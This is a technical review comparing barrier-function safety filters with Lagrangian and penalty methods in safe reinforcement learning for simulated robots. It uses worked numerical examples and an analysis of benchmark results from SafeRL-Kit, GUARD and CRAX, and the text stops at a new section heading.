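# Barrier-based and Lagrangian methods for per-step safety in reinforcement learning: what the experiments show

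## The per-step constraint and the two families of methods

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At every time step the learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes (runs from a starting state to some end) it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. The learner must try new actions to improve, and some of them will be dangerous. This matters much more on a robot or a car than in a video game, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to build safety requirements into the training loop.

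Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, classify safe reinforcement learning methods by how they handle a dangerous action. Soft methods execute it and aim to learn a policy that eventually meets the safety requirement. Hard methods replace it before execution. Some methods also filter actions but guarantee safety only with a stated probability. Barrier-based methods, which come from control engineering, are hard methods, while Lagrangian methods, which come from constrained optimisation, are soft. Researchers have compared the two many times, usually on simulated robots that must not touch certain objects. Interpreting those experiments requires knowing which constraint each family is designed to satisfy, because the constraints often differ.

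### Two kinds of constraint

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second signal to the reward, the cost, which in the simplest case is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other. A cumulative constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode:

E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

where d is the cost threshold. (Many papers discount later costs, and some limit the average cost per step instead of the total.) Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, mention average latency in a mobile network, which is just the sort of quantity that suits this constraint: one slow packet does little harm if the others are quick.

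*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a state-wise constraint as a limit on the cost of every transition in every episode. In one of its examples, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single drop violates the constraint, however many times the robot has put the glass down safely.

Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit d is 25. Policy A spends 20 steps in a forbidden zone in every episode. Policy B spends 200 steps there in one episode out of ten and avoids it in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 20, so both satisfy the cumulative constraint, but both break the state-wise constraint at their first step inside the zone. Expected cost doesn't distinguish the two policies, although Policy A never completes a safe episode and Policy B does 90% of the time. A chance constraint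 would set a minimum for the probability of a safe episode. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list it as a separate requirement (the probability of staying safe at all steps must be at least 1 − δ). They also warn that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes control expected cost without guaranteeing that a trajectory stays in the safe set.

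Setting d = 0 closes the gap only for a policy whose true expected cost is exactly zero. Costs of this kind are never negative, so such a policy takes no unsafe steps, except in episodes that have probability zero. But a learner can only estimate its expected cost by averaging over the episodes it has run, and it goes through many other policies before reaching its final one. The survey by Zhao and colleagues therefore separates state-wise safety after convergence from state-wise safety during training, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe too. One would expect the two families to differ most on the second, stricter standard.

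### Checking the action before the robot carries it out

Safety over a whole trajectory is awkward to verify, since it concerns every future state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the standard way round this, which is to find a function of the state that replaces the question about trajectories with a test at a single point. A barrier function h is one such function. It is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and the barrier condition limits how far h may fall in one step. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use this discrete-time form:

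h(next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now), with η between 0 and 1

This condition suffices because, if h starts at or above zero, it is at least (1 − η) times its starting value after one step, at least (1 − η)² times that value after two, and so on, and none of these numbers is negative. The parameter η sets how early the condition starts to bind. At η = 1, the next state only has to be safe. At η = 0, h may not fall, so the robot may not move any closer to the danger. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same range, from a permissive check at 1 to damped, early intervention near 0.

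For most machines, h must depend on speed as well as position, because a system can be clear of an obstacle but moving too fast to stop in time. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle heading for an obstacle at high speed. Similarly, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so it cannot stop within 0.10 m of clear floor. The safe set must exclude such states. Formally, from every state in the set, some allowed sequence of controls must keep the system in the set forever. Finding an h that meets this condition can be the hardest part of the job. Cheng and colleagues assume a valid one and acknowledge that finding it is difficult and computationally demanding.

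A safety index φ does the same work with the opposite sign: it is at or below zero on the safe set and positive when danger is near. In the implicit safe set paper, Zhao and colleagues allow an action only if

φ(next) ≤ max( φ(now) − η, 0 )

This η is a fixed amount, whereas the η of the barrier condition is a fraction. While φ is positive, it has to drop by at least η per step until it reaches zero. Once it is at or below zero, any action that keeps it there is acceptable. If φ = −h, the index therefore allows the same actions inside the safe set as a barrier condition with η = 1, and any earlier restriction on approaching the boundary has to be built into φ. Designers therefore build φ from the distance to the obstacle plus weighted terms for how quickly that distance is shrinking. Sign conventions vary across this literature. Kushwaha and Biron, for instance, write barrier functions with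 h ≤ 0 as the safe side.

Either condition only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. The safety filter does the correcting. At each step it takes the proposed action and solves

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² over the available actions a, subject to the barrier or safety-index condition

and the robot executes the solution. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it as it is. Where the condition is linear in the action, this is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle in real time. Where no formula for the dynamics exists, Zhao and colleagues search for a suitable action by querying a simulator one step ahead. There are also filters that do nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set and then hand over to a backup controller. Wang and colleagues note that these are the least restrictive in principle but can make the motion erratic when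 the policy keeps pushing towards the edge.

A delivery robot has to cross a room with a forbidden zone in the middle. Its distance from the edge of the zone is h, and its action is its speed towards the zone. We ignore inertia, so the robot can change speed instantly. It is 0.10 m from the edge, a time step lasts 0.1 s, η is 0.5, and the policy proposes 1 m/s. At that speed, h would drop to zero in one step. The condition requires h(next) to be at least 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 m, so the robot may cover at most 0.05 m, and the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing 1 m/s, the margin halves at each step, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025 m, and the robot approaches the zone without entering it.

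Now let the robot really move 2.5 times as fast as commanded, and let the filter's model leave this out.

| Commanded speed | Margin after one step, model correct | Margin after one step, robot 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (proposed) | 0.00 m | −0.15 m |
| 0.5 m/s (filtered) | 0.05 m | −0.025 m |

The filtered robot actually travels at 1.25 m/s, covers 0.125 m, and ends up 2.5 cm inside the zone. It would be 15 cm inside without the filter, so the filter reduces the violation but doesn't prevent it. More generally, if the robot moves k times as fast as the model predicts and the filter has cut the speed to the limit, the remaining margin is (1 − kη) · h(now). With η = 0.5, the robot stays out of the zone for any error up to a factor of 2, and with η = 0.4 it would just have stayed out at the factor of 2.5 in this example. A smaller η therefore makes the filter more tolerant of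 model error, but it also slows the approach even when the model is right.

There may also be no available action that meets the condition, because the motors are too weak or the set was badly chosen. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow the filter a slack ε, so that h(next) need only reach (1 − η) · h(now) − ε. They penalize slack heavily (with a weight of 10¹², for example) so that the filter uses it only when necessary. If the slack never exceeds ε, then h never falls below −ε/η, so the guarantee still holds, but for a slightly larger set than the designer wanted. With η = 0.5 and up to 1 cm of slack per step, the delivery robot could end up 2 cm inside the zone.

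### Executing the action and charging for it

A standard Lagrangian method applies no test beforehand. The robot executes whatever the policy proposes, the learner records the cost, and training maximises

J_R − λ · ( J_C − d )

where J_R is the policy's expected reward, J_C its expected cost, and λ ≥ 0 the multiplier. One can read λ as the price of an unsafe step. While the policy changes so as to increase this quantity, the method changes λ so as to decrease it, and gradient descent with a step size α gives the update

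λ ← max( 0, λ + α · ( J_C − d ) )

The price goes up while cost is above the threshold and comes down while cost is below it.

The delivery robot's short route passes through the forbidden zone for 3 steps and earns a reward of 10, while a detour avoids the zone and earns 8. Suppose the threshold is 0, λ starts at 0, α = 0.05, and the method updates λ after every ten episodes. The penalized reward is 10 − 3λ for the short route and 8 for the detour, so the detour becomes preferable once λ exceeds 2/3. As long as the robot takes the short route, it averages 3 steps in the zone per episode, and each update adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 to λ. After four updates λ is 0.60, and the fifth raises it to 0.75, above 2/3. By then the robot has driven 50 episodes and spent 150 steps in the zone.

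If anything, this example underestimates the number of unsafe steps, because it assumes that the policy switches routes as soon as the multiplier is large enough. A real policy changes gradually and relies on noisy estimates. The figure of 150 also depends as much on the step size as on the method. The switch would take one update and 30 unsafe steps with α = 0.5, but 45 updates and 1,350 unsafe steps with α = 0.005. Liu and colleagues encountered this sensitivity in practice. They ran a time-consuming grid search over the initial multiplier and learning rate of their Lagrangian baseline, and still attributed its poor result on one task to bad initial values.

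A penalty baseline is simpler. It subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward for each unsafe step, so it is a Lagrangian method with a fixed, hand-chosen multiplier. In the example, the robot eventually goes round the zone if p is above 2/3 and stays on the short route permanently if p is below 2/3, but nobody knows this threshold in advance. Setting p too high can also hinder learning. Suppose p is 10 and the robot's first attempts at the detour still clip the zone once per episode. These attempts earn 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than the zero reward for standing still, so the robot may never practise the detour enough to get it right.

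Zhao and colleagues (2024) call penalties "posterior measures" because they take effect only after the robot has visited an unsafe state, and argue that a robot also needs prior measures. This seems hard to dispute when constraints must hold during training, but it is not obvious when they must hold only afterwards, and experiments are needed to settle that case.

### Other things called a barrier

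The word "barrier" appears in two other places in this literature, where it does not involve a test on the action. Both uses could confuse a reader counting comparisons between barrier and Lagrangian methods.

One is interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), the method that Liu and colleagues introduced. It adds to the learner's objective a logarithmic term,

log( d − J_C ) / t

which plunges towards minus infinity as the expected cost J_C climbs towards the threshold d. The constant t sets how sharp the wall is. According to *CSPO* (2026), which restates the method, a larger t brings the term closer to a hard limit but makes the gradients steeper near it. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) relies on a similar term to keep the policies inside the limit while learning goes on, since they approach it from the interior. So there is a wall, and it can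 even stand during training, but it surrounds the expected cost of whole episodes. Policies A and B from earlier, with an expected cost of 20 against a threshold of 25, are both on the permitted side of it.

IPO is in fact a close relative of the Lagrangian method. The optimality proof that Liu and colleagues give shows the logarithm acting as a multiplier of size

λ = 1 / ( t · ( d − J_C ) )

With t = 20, the penalty for an unsafe step is 0.01 when J_C is 5 units below the limit d, and 1 when it is 0.05 units below. IPO computes this penalty directly from the remaining margin, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method would have to find it over many updates. IPO cannot express a limit of d = 0 when costs are never negative, because d − J_C is then never positive and its logarithm is undefined. The proof also requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

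Liu and colleagues report that IPO did better overall than a Lagrangian baseline on three simulated robot tasks, with limits of 0.1, 5 and 50 on the discounted cost. These experiments compare two ways of meeting a cumulative constraint. In the task with the limit of 0.1, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, and a policy can comply while occasionally picking up a bomb. Even if the result is sound, it is not evidence about whether a per-step barrier condition works better than a Lagrange multiplier.

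The remaining use of a barrier is as a term in the reward or in the loss that trains the policy, sometimes weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Kushwaha and Biron review several such methods. One of them, for lane keeping, adds barrier functions to the running cost and scales them with a coefficient that trades safety against performance. For the delivery robot, one could subtract from the reward a weight w times the shortfall in the barrier condition. At 1 m/s the shortfall is 0.05 m, so the penalty is 0.05w, but the robot still drives at 1 m/s.

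This still improves on a plain penalty in one respect. The step at 1 m/s ends exactly on the edge of the zone, where h is zero and the state counts as safe, so a 0-or-1 cost would miss it, while the barrier term penalizes it one step before anything goes wrong. But the learner can still accept the penalty, and Kushwaha and Biron class the resulting safety as soft and sensitive to the choice of weights. Of the three uses, only the barrier condition inside a filter rules an action out.

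### What the mechanisms predict

If the robot starts in the safe set, the model is accurate, and every safe state offers at least one action that meets the condition, then a filter should prevent all violations during training, from the first episode on, however bad the policy is. A Lagrangian learner or a penalty baseline should produce some, since it has to enter unsafe states to learn how they are penalized, and the number should vary widely with tuning. An experiment in which the filter has fewer training violations is therefore not very surprising. Many violations by a filtered learner would be more informative, because at least one of the three assumptions must then have failed.

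Reward is harder to compare, partly because the two families may be solving different problems. With a threshold of 25, the robot is allowed to take the short route, which has 3 unsafe steps and earns 10. Under the state-wise constraint, it must take the detour and can earn no more than 8. For this reason alone, a Lagrangian method with a loose threshold should earn more reward, regardless of how well it learns.

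At equal strictness, a filter can help or hinder learning. It makes the smallest change that meets the condition, which in the example slows the robot in front of the zone but never steers it around, so the policy still has to supply the detour. Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2023 survey that a safety layer distorts the reward signal, which makes it hard for the underlying policy to improve, and that freedom to visit unsafe states can help a learner find better rewards. Cheng and colleagues expect a filter to speed up learning, because it keeps the learner from spending episodes in regions that no good policy would visit, provided that each new version of the policy builds on the filter's corrections. For example, if a car's policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next version should start from the steering the car actually did. In a naive design,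 it starts from the proposed collision course. Their design therefore adds the filter's past corrections to the policy before each new round of learning. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task and on whether the implementation carries these corrections forward.

Model error should hurt the filter more, because a model-free Lagrangian learner doesn't rely on a model. If the robot runs 2.5 times too fast, it enters the zone more often, and the Lagrange multiplier rises in response, increasing the penalty for entering. The filter would keep approving 0.5 m/s indefinitely unless someone built in similar feedback, as Cheng and colleagues do. They fit a Gaussian process (a statistical model that returns an estimate with an error bar) to the gap between predicted and observed motion, and require the barrier condition to hold at the pessimistic end of the error bar. The guarantee then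 holds only with probability 1 − δ, but in their pendulum simulation this method handled a 40% error in the assumed mass and length. Zhao and colleagues query a simulator instead of using equations of motion, so the filter's decisions are only as good as the simulator.

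## What the benchmark suites compare

A benchmark suite bundles simulated robots, tasks, cost signals and learning algorithms so that researchers can test many methods under the same conditions. A suite with both a barrier filter and a Lagrangian method would be a good place to compare the two families, but most of the popular suites are built around methods that never check an action against a barrier function or a safety index. The closest substitutes in the large comparisons are two methods that correct actions using a learned estimate of cost, and their results don't necessarily apply to filters in general.

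### The older suites and their methods

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and several later suites borrow from it. Its robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists only three safe learning methods in it: Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update so that the expected cost should stay below a set threshold. All three constrain cumulative cost and execute whatever action the policy outputs.

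Safety Gym measures cost throughout training as well as for the final policy, so it could show the main advantage expected of a filter. But it doesn't provide equations of motion, because a physics engine computes how the robot moves. A filter that needs a formula for the motion therefore can't be used directly. Researchers can still query the engine one step ahead, as the implicit safe set algorithm does, but they have to add the filter themselves.

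Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) has four safe methods, including CPO, and only navigation tasks. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) covers a wider range of tasks, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control. Researchers often run it with one of two companion libraries, SafePO and OmniSafe, which consist mainly of Lagrangian methods and relatives of CPO. Barrier methods are at most a minor part of these libraries, and comparisons usually focus on the final policy's reward and cost. Like Safety Gym, both suites leave the dynamics inside the physics engine.

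The exception is safe-control-gym (2022), which includes barrier-function filters and gives controllers the equations of motion in symbolic form. Its systems are a cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions, and Zhao and colleagues criticise it for supporting only very simple dynamics. The suites with more complicated machines mostly omit barrier methods, probably because a valid barrier function is much easier to find for a cart-pole than for a four-legged robot.

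### Correcting actions with a learned cost

The two stand-ins are Safety Layer and Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). Both resemble safety filters because they change the proposed action before the robot executes it, but they enforce a different condition.

Safety Layer learns a linear model of the next step's cost and solves

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to c_now + g(s) · a ≤ d

where c_now is the cost of the last step, d is the allowed cost, and g(s) is the output of a neural network that estimates how much each component of the action adds to the cost. With a single constraint there is no need for a solver. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the layer subtracts just enough of g(s) to satisfy it.

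This is the same kind of projection as in a barrier filter, but it looks only one step ahead. Take the earlier robot, which moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 0.5 m to stop. With a time step of 0.1 s and a perfect cost model, Safety Layer first intervenes when the next step would end inside the forbidden zone, so the robot is already less than 0.10 m from the edge. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it stops at least 0.40 m inside the zone. A properly designed barrier function would have started braking 0.5 m from the edge, but Safety Layer's condition doesn't account for stopping distance.

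Setting d to 0, as GUARD does, causes another problem. Outside the zone c_now is also 0, so the condition becomes g(s) · a ≤ 0. Suppose the robot is far from any hazard, the network returns g = 0.01 instead of 0, and the policy proposes a speed of 1. The predicted cost of 0.01 is above the limit, so the layer cuts the speed to 0. With d = 0.1 it would have left the action alone. A zero limit therefore makes the layer respond to the sign of g(s) regardless of its size, so small errors in the network can block harmless movements.

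USL replaces the one-step cost with Q_c(s, a), a learned estimate of the total discounted cost that will follow if the robot takes action a now. While Q_c exceeds a limit δ, USL adjusts the action in the direction that lowers Q_c, taking up to 20 small steps. USL can therefore respond to violations well before they happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps from now adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to Q_c, well above the usual limit of δ = 0.1. But Q_c is an expectation, so a 5% chance of an immediate violation adds only 0.05, which is not enough on its own to trigger a correction.

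Neither method can protect the robot at the start of training, since both must observe costs before they can predict them. A barrier filter with a known model doesn't have this problem.

### SafeRL-Kit: five methods on six tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced USL in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* and also released a toolkit called SafeRL-Kit. They sought a final policy that is safe at every step, and they say explicitly that they did not aim to prevent violations during training. They assign that goal to methods with a known dynamics model or a carefully designed energy function, naming the barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues and an earlier version of the implicit safe set algorithm. They therefore left both out of the experiments.

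The comparison covers five safe methods: Safety Layer; Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk of the proposed action is too high; an ordinary Lagrangian method; FAC, a Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state; and USL. All five build on TD3, a standard learner without constraints, which also serves as the reference. The cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the two cost measures are violation rates, with "episodic cost rate" covering the final policy and "total cost rate" covering the whole of training. Each cell below gives the return, the final violation rate and the training violation rate, averaged over five random seeds.

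| Task | USL | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | TD3 (no constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 966 / 0.6% / 0.6% | 936 / 12.7% / 8.0% | 966 / 15.1% / 8.3% | 897 / 27.2% / 8.0% | 979 / 1.1% / 1.9% | 1382 / 95.3% / 62.6% |
| Stabilization | 228 / 0.0% / 1.8% | 223 / 7.0% / 18.3% | 204 / 0.1% / 16.6% | 232 / 0.0% / 9.1% | 214 / 0.0% / 2.1% | 238 / 12.9% / 20.0% |
| PathTracking | 242 / 0.2% / 5.4% | 206 / 18.8% / 39.4% | 229 / 6.2% / 25.1% | 241 / 5.8% / 12.2% | 218 / 6.3% / 11.9% | 249 / 48.4% / 42.2% |
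| SafetyGym | 6.4 / 1.5% / 3.1% | 13.6 / 5.2% / 5.8% | 12.2 / 4.1% / 6.4% | 12.3 / 2.5% / 4.3% | 9.7 / 1.8% / 4.0% | 13.7 / 5.4% / 12.8% |
| PandaPush | 0.96 / 0.2% / 1.6% | 0.55 / 6.3% / 12.9% | 0.89 / 0.7% / 6.2% | 0.77 / 6.3% / 10.4% | 0.92 / 3.5% / 4.3% | 0.16 / 12.6% / 12.4% |
| SafeDriving | 0.73 / 0.9% / 1.3% | 0.73 / 2.6% / 4.0% | 0.78 / 2.8% / 5.4% | 0.74 / 1.9% / 2.3% | 0.69 / 0.7% / 1.3% | 0.80 / 3.8% / 6.2% |

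In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot must not run too fast. The other tasks, in order, are to balance a cart-pole, fly a quadrotor in a circle without leaving a rectangle, steer a point-shaped robot past hazards, push a cube around an obstacle with a robot arm, and drive a car in traffic.

Safety Layer's final policy is safer than the Lagrangian one only on SpeedLimit, and FAC beats it on all six tasks, both at the end and during training. On PathTracking, Safety Layer breaks the constraint on 39.4% of training steps, only slightly below the 42.2% for the learner that ignores safety. Zhang and colleagues attribute these poor results to errors in the linear cost model and to correcting for only one step at a time. The high violation rate during training also comes partly from the set-up, because Safety Layer and Recovery RL don't use their corrections for the first 20% of training.

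The cart-pole and quadrotor tasks come from safe-control-gym, so their equations of motion were available and one could have run a real barrier filter on them. Safety Layer ended with violation rates of 7.0% and 18.8% on these tasks, but one can infer very little from those figures about how a barrier method would have done.

USL has the lowest final violation rate on five of the six tasks, and its developers conclude that it combines high returns with almost no violations. The results mostly support this, but SafetyGym is a clear exception. USL's return there is 6.4, against 12.3 for the Lagrangian method, so it gives up about half the return to reduce the violation rate from 2.5% to 1.5%. That is still 15 unsafe steps in every 1,000, which is far from satisfying a state-wise constraint.

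It would also be a mistake to credit USL's success to filtering, because the correction is only half of the method. The other half trains the policy to minimise

−Q(s, a) + κ · max( 0, Q_c(s, a) − δ )

where Q is the estimated future reward and κ is fixed at 5. This is a penalty on predicted cost with a hand-chosen weight, so USL is a penalty method with a correction step attached. The authors tested the halves separately on two tasks:

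| Version of USL | SpeedLimit: return | SpeedLimit: final / training violations | PathTracking: return | PathTracking: final / training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 966 | 0.6% / 0.6% | 242 | 0.1% / 5.4% |
| Penalty only | 1016 | 5.1% / 2.5% | 242 | 0.5% / 8.7% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.9% / 13.3% | 212 | 0.6% / 18.2% |
| Neither | 1382 | 95.3% / 62.6% | 245 | 24.2% / 42.2% |

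On SpeedLimit, the penalty prevents most of the violations. The correction alone leaves the robot speeding on 38.9% of steps, presumably because the unconstrained policy's actions are so far from safe ones that 20 small corrective steps are not enough. On PathTracking, either the penalty or the correction is nearly sufficient by the end, but the correction alone has about twice as many training violations as the penalty alone. A learned filter is unreliable at first, and without the penalty, the policy behind it is not trained to avoid danger. If the filter had an accurate model, one would expect it to have fewer violations than the penalty.

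Some of the published numbers are questionable. The unconstrained learner's result on PathTracking is 48.4% in one table and 24.2% in the other. Safety Layer and the Lagrangian method have the same final rate on PandaPush, 6.28 ± 4.44, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem affects the overall pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also ran CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on the cart-pole with a cumulative cost limit of 0. All three failed to improve their policies and still incurred some cost. Correcting actions also takes time. On the team's desktop machine, a Lagrangian policy could issue 2,000 commands per second, Safety Layer 1,250 and USL 400, though 400 is plenty for many robots.

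### GUARD: two incompatible conclusions

GUARD reuses parts of Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit and is much larger. It defines 72 test suites by combining four tasks, nine robots and two kinds of obstacle: static hazards, and "ghosts" that move slowly towards the robot. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of targets, in Push it pushes a ball to them, in Chase it follows moving objects, and in Defense it keeps moving objects out of a protected area. Results cover 45 of the 72 suites, 36 with hazards and 9 with ghosts.

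All eight algorithms are model-free and share the same base, TRPO, with the same network sizes and training procedure. Plain TRPO is the unconstrained reference. Zhao and colleagues divide the other seven into three groups:

- "Lagrangian-based": TRPO-Lagrangian, FAC and IPO
- CPO-based: CPO and PCPO, a variant that takes a step towards higher reward and then projects the policy back into the constraint set
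- "hierarchical": Safety Layer and USL

The target cost is 0 for every safe method. Most robots train for 6 million steps, but the Ant and the Walker are harder to control and train for 30 million. To compare results across tasks, the authors divide each method's reward and cost by those of unconstrained TRPO and cap the reward ratio at 1. A normalised cost of 0.5 means half the cost of a learner that ignores safety. They report the cost of the final policy and the cost per step over all of training.

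The "hierarchical" methods train as plain TRPO for the first third of the run and use the data from this phase to pre-train their cost models, so they cannot be safe from the first episode.

The paper draws two conclusions about these groups. In the overall results, Zhao and colleagues write that the hierarchical methods reduce cost better than the CPO-based and Lagrangian ones, at some expense in reward. In the analysis by category a few pages later, they rank the Lagrangian group as the safest, the CPO-based group next and the hierarchical group last. Both can't be true in general, but the tables for individual tasks show where each one holds. These are the final costs per episode on the Goal task with static hazards, with the reward in brackets:

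| Robot | TRPO (no constraint) | TRPO-Lagrangian | FAC | Safety Layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 (26.2) | 2.5 (25.5) | 2.2 (27.0) | 3.5 (19.1) | 7.0 (24.7) |
| Drone | 1.7 (19.6) | 1.0 (17.5) | 1.1 (17.0) | 0.2 (11.0) | 1.1 (17.4) |
| Arm3 (three joints) | 23.9 (19.9) | 2.1 (6.1) | 3.3 (10.1) | 0.5 (4.2) | 8.7 (15.7) |
| Arm6 (six joints) | 15.0 (4.4) | 6.9 (1.2) | 9.0 (2.4) | 14.2 (2.1) | 9.4 (2.6) |
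| Ant (four legs) | 8.0 (59.4) | 2.8 (35.0) | 5.7 (48.3) | 46.0 (24.1) | 9.2 (59.2) |

The first conclusion holds for Safety Layer on the Drone and on Arm3. The second holds on the Point, on Arm6 and above all on the Ant, where Safety Layer ends with almost six times the cost of a learner with no safety mechanism. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear cost model, which becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. A filter that relies on an inaccurate model can push the robot into hazards.

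The first conclusion fits the results poorly across all 45 combinations. Safety Layer has a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in only 8 of them: all five with the Drone, two of the five with Arm3, and one with the Humanoid. USL has a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in 3, all with the Drone. In 15 of the 45, Safety Layer's final cost is higher than that of unconstrained TRPO. The ranking by category fits the results much better, even though the main comparison of the categories uses only four suites, which include the low-dimensional Point and the high-dimensional Ant but not the Drone or Arm3.

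GUARD's results only partly fit the common summary, similar to the paper's own, that action correction works for simple robots and fails for complicated ones. On the Point, the simplest robot in the suite, Safety Layer halves the cost, but TRPO-Lagrangian does better on cost and keeps almost all of the reward. Moving obstacles also matter. On Arm3, Safety Layer has a lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian with hazards (0.5 against 2.1), but a higher cost when ghosts replace them (10.8 against 7.5).

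Safety Layer gets little reward where it is safest. With the Drone, it gets 56% of the unconstrained reward, compared with 89% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Its final cost with the Drone on the Defense task is the only zero among the 360 final costs in the tables, but its reward there is the lowest of the eight algorithms. The zero limit on its linear cost model can block harmless movements, which may be part of the reason. By contrast, in SafeRL-Kit, where the limit is 0.1, Safety Layer keeps the full return on the SafetyGym task but barely lowers the final violation rate.

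Safety Layer's training costs on Arm3 reflect the unconstrained first third of its run. It has the lowest final cost, but its average cost per training step is 0.0115, twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.0057. Plain TRPO averages 0.0293. If plain TRPO's cost is roughly steady over the run, the unconstrained third would account for about 0.0098 of Safety Layer's average, or some 85%, so most of the violations would have happened before the layer was switched on. This results from how GUARD trains Safety Layer, and a filter that started with a valid model would not have the same problem.

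Grouping the methods also makes the results harder to interpret, because methods in the same group behave very differently. On Arm robots, Zhao and colleagues find that Lagrangian methods struggle to earn reward, while hierarchical methods do well on both reward and safety. But no single hierarchical method does well on both on Arm3, where the group's average combines the low cost of Safety Layer, which has a reward of 4.2, with the high reward of USL, which has a cost of 8.7. FAC, from the "Lagrangian-based" group, beats the hierarchical average on both reward (10.1 against 9.9) and cost (3.3 against 4.6).

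IPO is largely responsible for the low Lagrangian average. On the Ant, its reward is 2.6, compared with 35.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 48.3 for FAC. Excluding IPO raises the Lagrangian methods' average on that robot from 48% to 70% of the unconstrained reward. GUARD gives IPO the same limit of 0 as the other methods, but IPO's logarithmic term cannot express that limit, so GUARD's version cannot be following the published objective exactly.

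USL is the most puzzling case. It was the best method in SafeRL-Kit but is nearly useless in much of GUARD. On the Point it lowers the cost only from 7.5 to 7.0, and on the Ant it has a higher cost than plain TRPO. The most likely explanation is that GUARD uses only half of the method. Its description of USL mentions only the gradient-based correction, and its hyperparameters include the number and size of the corrections but no penalty weight κ. This matches the correction-only version that did so badly on SpeedLimit in Zhang and colleagues' test. The change of base algorithm may also contribute.

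Finally, each GUARD result averages only two random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on eight tasks of their own, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, compared with 40% with three and 22% with five. If GUARD's results are similarly noisy, the gap between 2.5 and 3.5 on the Point could easily be chance. The results for the Drone and the Ant are more trustworthy because, for each robot, Safety Layer and TRPO-Lagrangian rank in the same order in all five of its suites.

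### What CRAX changed

The SafeRL-Kit and GUARD results date from 2022 and 2023, and evaluations have become more thorough since. CRAX, which appeared in 2026, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its peak speed is 25 to 180 times as high. Tomilin and colleagues can therefore use ten seeds, 500 million steps per run and a sweep over each method's hyperparameters, for eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They estimate that the full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor and would take nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

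The choice of methods, by contrast, has moved away from correcting actions. CRAX compares seven safe learning methods, none of which corrects actions, so it leaves out even Safety Layer and USL. Two are Lagrangian methods, a standard one and one with a more responsive rule for updating the multiplier. Two use penalties: a baseline that subtracts cost from reward, and P3O, which increases its penalty while the policy breaks the constraint. The other three are FOCOPS, which limits both expected cost and the size of policy updates; CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost; and a version of PPO that gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. The paper lists model-based methods and constraints other than cumulative cost as future work.

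They call a policy safe if its final cost per episode is below 25, and report violations during training separately. Policy A from earlier, which takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode, would pass. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, passes in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. For some tasks, a cost of 25 doesn't correspond to 25 unsafe steps, because the cost grows with how far the robot enters a hazard or how high it rises above a limit.

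Under this standard the Lagrangian baseline is the most reliable method, with safe policies in 96% of the combinations, but it has the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of the 24. P3O has the highest reward in 8 and is safe in 71%. The simple penalty baseline is safe in 50%. These results are useful for understanding how to meet a cumulative limit, and with ten seeds they are more reliable than anything in GUARD. For a comparison with barrier methods, CRAX so far offers mainly a fast simulator. It reaches about a million steps per second on the simpler tasks, which could make it much faster to try out an action one step ahead before executing it.

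## Violations during training

None of the large benchmarks compares a filter that has a properly designed safety condition with a Lagrangian learner. A few smaller studies make this comparison, or a close one, and count violations from the first episode. Most of their results match the prediction that a filter prevents every violation when its assumptions hold. The more important questions are therefore what the filter had to know in advance and what went wrong in the exceptions.

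### A cost limit of zero in Safety Gym

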